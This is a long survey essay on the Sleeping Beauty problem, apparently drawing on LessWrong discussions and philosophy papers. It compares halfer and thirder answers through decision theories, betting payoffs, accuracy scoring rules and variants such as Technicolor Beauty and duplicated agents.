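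CDT can go wrong in other games, even when nobody disputes the probabilities. One of Conitzer's examples has no coin. Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it every time. Suppose she is sure that she presses the same button on both of the other days. If that button is Left, pressing Right now raises her total from $200 to $300. If it is Right, pressing Right now raises her total from nothing to $100. Under CDT she therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, when always pressing Left would have given her $200. She is right to think the three days equally likely, so a poor result in a betting game doesn't prove that a player's credences are wrong.

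Letting Beauty randomise helps only partly. If she presses Right with a probability of about 15% each time, she averages about $221, the best she can do with any fixed probability. CDT permits this, because if she expects to follow that policy on the other days, Left and Right look equally good today. But for the same reason, CDT also permits pressing Right with a probability of about 85%, which averages $79, the worst result of any fixed probability. It also permits always pressing Right, if she expects to do so on the other days.

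*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) asks whether a CDT agent with suitable beliefs about where she is can always justify the policy that is best in advance. Piccione and Rubinstein had shown that a thirder can if the only other choices that matter are her own at other awakenings. Cooper and colleagues wanted to include cases where someone else predicts her choice or reasons similarly.

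They start with Newcomb's problem. A predictor offers someone a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box. He has put $1 million in the closed box only if he predicted that she would leave the clear one. CDT normally recommends taking both, since nothing she does now can change what is inside. But she might think there is an even chance that she is a simulation the predictor is running to make his prediction. Leaving the clear box is then worth $499,500 more on average, because if she is the simulation, her choice causes him to fill the closed box. If he tosses a coin to decide whether to run the simulation, she also faces Beauty's problem, because she chooses once after heads and twice after tails. Halfers and thirders disagree about how likely she is to be the simulation.

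Cooper and colleagues found that beliefs of this kind can reconcile CDT with the best advance policy, provided that the other party's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's own. They also proved that no reasonable set of beliefs will always work if a tiny change in her policy can make the other party's behaviour jump. Even in the smooth cases, CDT permits the best policy without requiring it. In one of their examples it also permits the worst, so an agent who wants the best policy still has to compare policies.

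### Choosing the policy directly

In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, an agent chooses the policy that looks best before she has observed anything, and then acts on it. An updateless Beauty gives heads and tails 1/2 each, adds up what each policy would earn, and never needs a credence in heads on waking. ata used the same method to calculate what Beauty should intend to guess. A commenter under ata's post remembered that Wei Dai had a similar approach to this problem but couldn't find it.

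Conitzer points out that someone might think Beauty, on waking, should go by her present beliefs rather than by what looked best on Sunday. Armstrong answers with a principle of consistency in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017), which presents a theory he first set out in 2011. If Beauty would want on Sunday to bind her later selves to a choice, and they will share her goals, she can resolve to be the kind of person who follows through. Armstrong uses only the ordinary probability of each coin result, Beauty's goals, and the fact that she will make the same choice at both awakenings. He assigns no probability to which awakening she is in, and argues that probability is the wrong tool for that question.

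He offers Beauty a ticket at each awakening that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and asks how much she should pay for it. If the price is *x* and all the gains go to one cause that she cares about, buying it every time is worth

1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) + 1/2 × (−*x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2,

so she should pay up to 2/3 of a pound. But suppose she treats her awakenings as separate people and wants the highest average benefit per person. After tails, two people each gain 1 − *x*, and the average is also 1 − *x*. The ticket is now worth 1/2 × (1 − *x*) + 1/2 × (−*x*), or 1/2 − *x*, so she should pay no more than half a pound. She looks like a thirder in the first case and a halfer in the second, though the ticket and the coin are the same.

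ata wanted the researchers to say how they would combine Beauty's scores. Armstrong adds that her own values can matter just as much. Roko had assumed that a chocolate bar at every awakening would make Beauty bet like a thirder. That follows if she thinks two bars eaten on separate days are twice as good as one, but not if she cares only about the average enjoyment of whoever is awake. The average also changes if she cares about outsiders. With one other person included, she should pay up to 4/7 of a pound, and with a very large number her limit approaches 2/3.

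Selfishness is ambiguous too. Suppose the experimenters create one woman after heads and two after tails, and each cares only about herself. If she counts a heads world containing only the other woman as neither a gain nor a loss, she should pay at most 2/3. If she regards whoever exists after heads as herself, she should pay at most 1/2.

### Dr Evil and his duplicate

ata's Dr Evil example depends on a further assumption, that duplicates will act alike. The caller in that example, Austin "Omega" Powers, tells Dr Evil that an exact replica of his moon base now stands where his laser is aimed. It contains a duplicate of Dr Evil, who is getting the same call and has a laser pointed at the moon. ata thought the decision was easy, because if Dr Evil fires he will blow both of them up, and if he doesn't he gains competitors at worst and allies at best. He can work this out without knowing how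 likely he is to be the original.

That is right about the probability, but firing destroys both bases only if the duplicate also fires. Under CDT, Dr Evil holds the duplicate's choice fixed. If the duplicate fires, Dr Evil dies whatever he does. If the duplicate doesn't fire, Dr Evil is safe either way and firing gets rid of a competitor, so he fires unless he would rather have an ally. The duplicate reasons identically, and they both die. No credence about which of them he is would change this, because the two positions are exactly alike. To get ata's answer, Dr Evil has to treat his own choice as evidence about the duplicate's, or choose a policy for both of them.

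Armstrong defends this with what he calls a self-confirming linking, a belief about how two agents' choices are related that comes true if both hold it. If Dr Evil and his duplicate both believe that they will choose alike, they reason the same way, hold their fire, and are right. A shared belief that they would choose differently would be wrong, because they would still reason identically and make the same choice. Armstrong's agents accept a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, and then choose the best option given that link.

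ata also wanted to cover agents whose reasoning is merely similar to one's own, and these are harder. They might want different things, in which case they need an agreed way to share the gains from cooperating. They might also only probably choose alike, and Armstrong leaves that case open.

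## Whether a question about belief remains

Beauty can choose the best policy without settling on a credence in heads. ata concluded that no question remains once she knows how the researchers will score her. But most people who argue about the puzzle think that she still believes something about the coin when she wakes, and that some beliefs are more reasonable than others, whatever the researchers pay.

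### Changing the stakes without changing the belief

neq1 had raised this objection in May, before ata wrote the post. Suppose someone asks you to guess how a coin landed. If you wrongly guess heads, nothing happens, but if you wrongly guess tails, he punches you in the stomach. You'll probably guess heads, but that doesn't make you certain that the coin landed heads. You just want to avoid the punch. neq1 thought that Beauty could likewise favour tails because it pays twice, while still thinking heads and tails equally likely.

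With an ordinary coin, we can separate the belief from the stakes by removing the punch and asking again. This doesn't work for Beauty, because once the researchers remove the second payment after tails, halfers and thirders both bet at even odds.

*Beauty and the Bets*, a later LessWrong post by a halfer, generalizes the argument. The value of betting on an outcome is the outcome's probability multiplied by what the bettor stands to gain, so two people can disagree about both numbers and still agree about the product. A halfer accounts for the extra tails awakening in the prizes, and a thirder accounts for it in the probability. If each uses a suitable decision theory, they agree about every betting scheme, so no scheme can show which credence is correct. *Beauty and the Bets* concludes that betting is a poor guide to probability. ata could accept the argument but conclude instead that halfers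 and thirders have nothing left to disagree about.

The author does give two reasons for preferring the halfer's calculation. One concerns an even-odds bet on heads that Beauty makes on Sunday. Someone who becomes more confident of tails would normally pay a small fee to cancel such a bet. A thirder becomes more confident of tails when she wakes, but if she pays the fee, she loses money in every run. To avoid this, she has to count each chance to cancel after tails as worth half as much, because she gets two chances to cancel a single bet. A halfer needs no such adjustment. The adjustment makes the thirder's calculation more awkward but not wrong.

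The other reason comes from Technicolor Beauty, a variant by the philosopher Michael Titelbaum. Beauty's room is red or blue at random on Monday and changes to the other colour on Tuesday. Suppose she may bet on tails once per experiment, risking $3 to win $2. If she always bets, she loses an average of 50 cents. If she bets only when the room is red, she bets in every tails run but in only half of the heads runs, so she gains an average of 1/2 × $2 − 1/4 × $3, or 25 cents. The author thinks thirders overlook this plan because they consider the colour irrelevant to the coin. A commenter replied that thirders can follow it too. On seeing red, a thirder gives tails a probability of 2/3 and expects to gain 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, or about 33 cents, so she bets.

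### Scoring beliefs for accuracy

samshap thought that ata had come close to answering the original question. The researchers ask for Beauty's credence, and samshap took a well-calibrated credence to be, by definition, the one with the best expected logarithmic score. On this view, ata's last bet asks the original question in other words, and the answer is 1/3. But samshap saw that this depends on adding up the penalties for every answer, since counting only the answers she remembers gives 1/2. If the interviewers write down her Monday answer and tell her about it later, and answers she has heard about count too, she should say 1/3 again. samshap preferred to count every answer, but had no decisive reason for it.

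One reader found this circular. The logarithmic rule rewards honesty when everyone understands what the forecaster believes. Beauty's beliefs are in dispute, so the rule can't define them.

Beauty's best answer changes if the researchers average the penalties within each run, so that a tails run counts no more than a heads run. If she always says 1/2, her penalty is now 1 bit. If she always says 1/3, her penalty is 1.585 bits after heads and 0.585 after tails, for an average of 1.085. She should therefore say 1/2, even though she still answers twice after tails and the researchers still use the logarithmic rule.

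Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, had already found the same split without money. They used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between a credence in heads and the truth, counted as 1 if the coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails. Lower scores are better. A credence of 1/3 scores 4/9 after heads and 1/9 at each awakening after tails.

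| Score | Within each run | Expected cost of saying 1/2 | Expected cost of saying 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (bits) | Added | 1.500 | 1.377 |
| Logarithmic (bits) | Averaged | 1.000 | 1.085 |
| Brier | Added | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| Brier | Averaged | 0.250 | 0.278 |

Kierland and Monton argued that if Beauty wants all the opinions she holds during the experiment to be accurate, she should minimise her total inaccuracy. If she cares only about the opinion she has now, she should minimise the average, because she can't tell which awakening she is in and the average is her best estimate of her present inaccuracy. They thought both goals were permissible and neither answer was wrong. This is close to ata's view, except that Beauty aims for the truth rather than a prize.

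Kierland and Monton did not think the choice was always free, though. In another of their cases, God tosses a coin while Beauty sleeps and, if it lands tails, creates a perfect duplicate of her on a duplicate Earth. They thought she should keep a credence of 1/2, because she has no reason to make her own beliefs less accurate in order to make someone else's more accurate. They then supposed that Beauty and any duplicate would each suffer pain equal to her own inaccuracy. If Beauty wants as little pain in the world as possible, she should hope on Sunday to wake with a credence of 1/3. Kierland and Monton thought her credence should still be 1/2, even though 1/3 would serve her goals better. If they are right, specifying a payoff doesn't settle what she should believe. Their argument rests on the intuition that other people's errors shouldn't affect her credence, but many people would share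 it.

Even "average" can be ambiguous. *Sleeping Beauty an accuracy based approach* considers repeated experiments, where one must also decide how to combine scores from different runs. Suppose there are two runs and we average over all the awakenings in both. There is a 1/4 chance that every awakening follows heads, a 1/2 chance that one in three does, and a 1/4 chance that none does. The best answer is then 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/3, or 5/12, the figure NancyLebovitz had suggested as a compromise. The best answer approaches 1/3 as the number of runs grows.

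### What people mean when they ask

Chris Leong, another LessWrong writer, recommended ata's post to newcomers but could see why some found it unsatisfying. When people ask how likely it is that the coin landed heads, they don't have a bet in mind, and few would name one if asked to clarify. Leong thought the two answers came from different intuitions about what a probability measures. Halfers want to measure something objective about the coin. They correct for Beauty's second awakening because they think it distorts the measurement, as if a malicious experimenter had recorded every tails result twice. Thirders want to know what Beauty should expect. If the researchers tell her the result at every awakening, she will hear "heads" about a third of the time, and she can't correct for the extra awakening because she can't detect it.

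Leong rejected only the most extreme thirder view, that a difference Beauty can't detect is meaningless. Suppose she measures an object, forgets everything except the number, and then measures an object twice as tall with a ruler whose marks are twice as far apart. She gets the same number, but anyone watching can see that the heights differ. In the end, Leong agreed with ata that choosing between the two meanings of "probability" is a matter of convention.

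A commenter thought halfers were really the more subjective camp, and gave an example. Alex sleeps in Beauty's room and wakes on just one of the two days, chosen at random. If he finds her awake, he should lower his credence in heads to 1/3, because he was certain to find her awake after tails but had only an even chance after heads. The commenter thought Beauty should still say 1/2, since Alex was equally likely to be awake with her whichever way the coin landed. They could then share everything they know and still disagree.

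Scoring them helps a little here. They are awake together once in every tails run and in half of the heads runs. If the researchers score only what they say when they meet, 1/3 is the best answer for both, and each run produces at most one score, so there is nothing to add or average. Another commenter agreed that Beauty's probability should be 1/3 once she sees Alex awake. But the same reasoning gives 1/3 if she sees him asleep, so it is hard to explain why she should say 1/2 before she looks. This question is about whether her beliefs are consistent and doesn't depend on what anyone pays her.

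### Balls in a box

*Why Two Valid Answers Approach is not Enough for Sleeping Beauty*, an earlier post by the same author as *Beauty and the Bets*, argues against ata's kind of solution. It says that people agree both answers are correct, then go on thinking that their own side has answered the real question. It also argues that the comparison with the falling tree is weak, because "sound" is a loose everyday word while mathematicians have defined "probability" precisely. A scoring rule can produce a number between 0 and 1 that isn't the probability of anything, so anyone who accepts both answers has to say which event each one is the probability of.

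The author credited the idea of two valid answers to Groisman (2008), whose paper *The end of Sleeping Beauty's nightmare* does try to identify the events. Groisman imagined a machine that tosses a fair coin many times, putting one green ball in a box after each heads and two red balls after each tails. The probability that the machine puts in a green ball on any toss is 1/2. But a third of the balls in the box are green, so the probability of drawing a green ball at random is 1/3. Groisman argued that putting in a green ball and drawing one are different events because they belong to different experimental setups, and that people confuse them because every green ball follows heads.

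Groisman made the question precise by describing an experiment, whereas ata described a payoff. Groisman also thought the researchers' question had a default meaning. They ask it when Beauty wakes, so they are asking whether this awakening is a heads awakening, and she should say 1/3. She hasn't changed her mind since Sunday, because her earlier credence of 1/2 was about the coin toss.

The halfer author objected that the box contains balls from many tosses, whereas Beauty's awakening comes from a single toss. A more faithful machine would toss once, put in the ball or balls, and then draw one at random, which gives green a probability of 1/2. *Revisiting the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2024) also reduces the example to one toss, and considers the probability of heads given that someone draws a ball of either colour. There is a ball to draw however the coin lands, so drawing one is no evidence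 about the toss. But the two-answers critic expected thirders to demand two draws after tails, since Beauty wakes twice, and that would restart the original argument.

The author thought this showed where the disagreement lies. Thirders treat "this awakening" as a random choice among three awakenings, and halfers treat it as the result of one coin toss, so at least one side must be wrong. A commenter replied that probability theory yields an answer under either assumption but can't determine which assumption to make. The commenter seems right about the mathematics, because both models obey the rules of probability. A defender of a single answer therefore needs another reason to choose one model.

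### Defences of a single answer

Zhang, a physicist, thinks that thirders confuse an event's weight with its probability. Suppose a game pays $1 for heads and $2 for tails. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the player has won $150, a third of it from heads, but that doesn't make the probability of heads 1/3. Zhang argues that thirders make the same mistake when they count awakenings, and that we should divide by the number of experiments instead. The comparison leaves out Beauty's uncertainty about which awakening she is in. If someone picked one of the 150 dollars at random, the probability that it came from heads would be 1/3. Zhang needs more than the game to show that Beauty's situation differs from this random pick.

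Zhang also has an answer to the problem about Alex, which has the same structure as Technicolor Beauty. Titelbaum argued that if Beauty should say 1/3 on seeing red and 1/3 on seeing blue, she should say 1/3 whether or not she sees the colour. Zhang accepts both figures but points out that the two observations overlap, because after tails she sees both colours. Over a whole run, she has a 3/4 chance of seeing red and a 3/4 chance of seeing blue. If heads has a probability of 1/2, its probability given that she sees red is (1/2 × 1/2) ÷ 3/4, or 1/3, so 1/2 is consistent with both figures. But here "she sees red" means that she sees it at some point in the run. A thirder means that she sees it now, and the room can't be both colours at once. To refute the thirder's argument, Zhang would have to show that a credence can't be about "now".

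Cisewski and co-authors (2016) reach different answers by asking what exactly Beauty experiences. Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, describes their model. Beauty wakes with some particular experience, perhaps including the hum of an air conditioner, and updates on the fact that she has it on Monday or Tuesday. Suppose that the experience has a small probability *p* on any day she wakes, and that if she has it on Monday and wakes on Tuesday, she has it again with probability *r*. The probability that she has it at least once is *p* after heads and 2*p* − *rp* after tails, so her credence in heads should be

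*p* / (*p* + 2*p* − *rp*) = 1/(3 − *r*).

If Tuesday always repeats Monday exactly, *r* is 1 and she should say 1/2. If the details vary independently, *r* is close to 0 and she should say about 1/3.

*Beauty and the Bets* has a similar case in which Beauty tosses a coin several times at each awakening. Its author is a halfer, but says that if she watches for one particular sequence and sees it, she should lower her credence in heads towards 1/3. Some sequence always comes up, so the author thinks she learns nothing from one she wasn't watching for. Ackermans objects that the model of Cisewski and co-authors leaves out Beauty's knowledge that she is awake today. To defeat ata's claim, they would have to show that this knowledge is irrelevant and that the puzzle fixes the value of *r*. The usual story specifies only that Beauty can't tell the days apart, so the details could still differ.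 Their model makes the question precise without a bet, but it also supports ata's suspicion that the original question was incomplete.

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, defends 1/2 by arguing that Beauty should average her accuracy rather than add it up. Schwarz asks how Beauty's beliefs should change between Sunday night and Monday morning. If only Monday mattered, she would do best to wake up certain that it was Monday, but after tails she would be just as certain of that on Tuesday. Both tails awakenings must therefore count, but how much they should count remains to be settled.

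Schwarz answers it with a case that involves no memory loss. Fred lives on a planet called Sunday. While he sleeps, a machine destroys his body and recreates it on a moon called Monday, and if a coin lands tails, it makes another copy on a moon called Tuesday. If Fred wants the highest total accuracy, he should wake with a credence of 2/3 in tails. By the same rule, people should grow more and more confident in any physical theory on which they constantly split into copies, even if they never see any evidence for it. Schwarz finds this unacceptable and prefers to maximize average accuracy, which keeps Fred's credence in tails at 1/2.

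Schwarz nevertheless agrees with thirders about the evidence. The rules of the experiment support the four combinations of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday equally, and being awake rules out heads-and-Tuesday, so Beauty's evidence supports heads to degree 1/3. But Schwarz thinks a rational belief must also take account of the person's earlier beliefs. Beauty should therefore believe heads to degree 1/2, even though her present evidence, taken alone, supports 1/3.

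In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) replies with a version in which Beauty has a lucid dream on both mornings, before the researchers decide whether to wake her. While dreaming, she should give each of the four combinations of coin result and day a credence of 1/4. When she wakes, she rules out heads-and-Tuesday and has a credence of 1/3 in heads. By Schwarz's reasoning about similar variants, averaging would also give 1/3 here, because she has the dreaming belief twice however the coin lands. But it would be odd if her answer depended on whether she had been dreaming.

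To refute ata, Schwarz would have to show both that earlier beliefs constrain later ones and that averaging is the right way to apply the constraint. Schwarz argues at length for averaging but doesn't expect to persuade readers who reject the constraint. But this disagreement is fairly clear without a bet. Two people could accept every calculation in ata's post and still disagree about whether Beauty, on waking, may set aside what she believed on Sunday.
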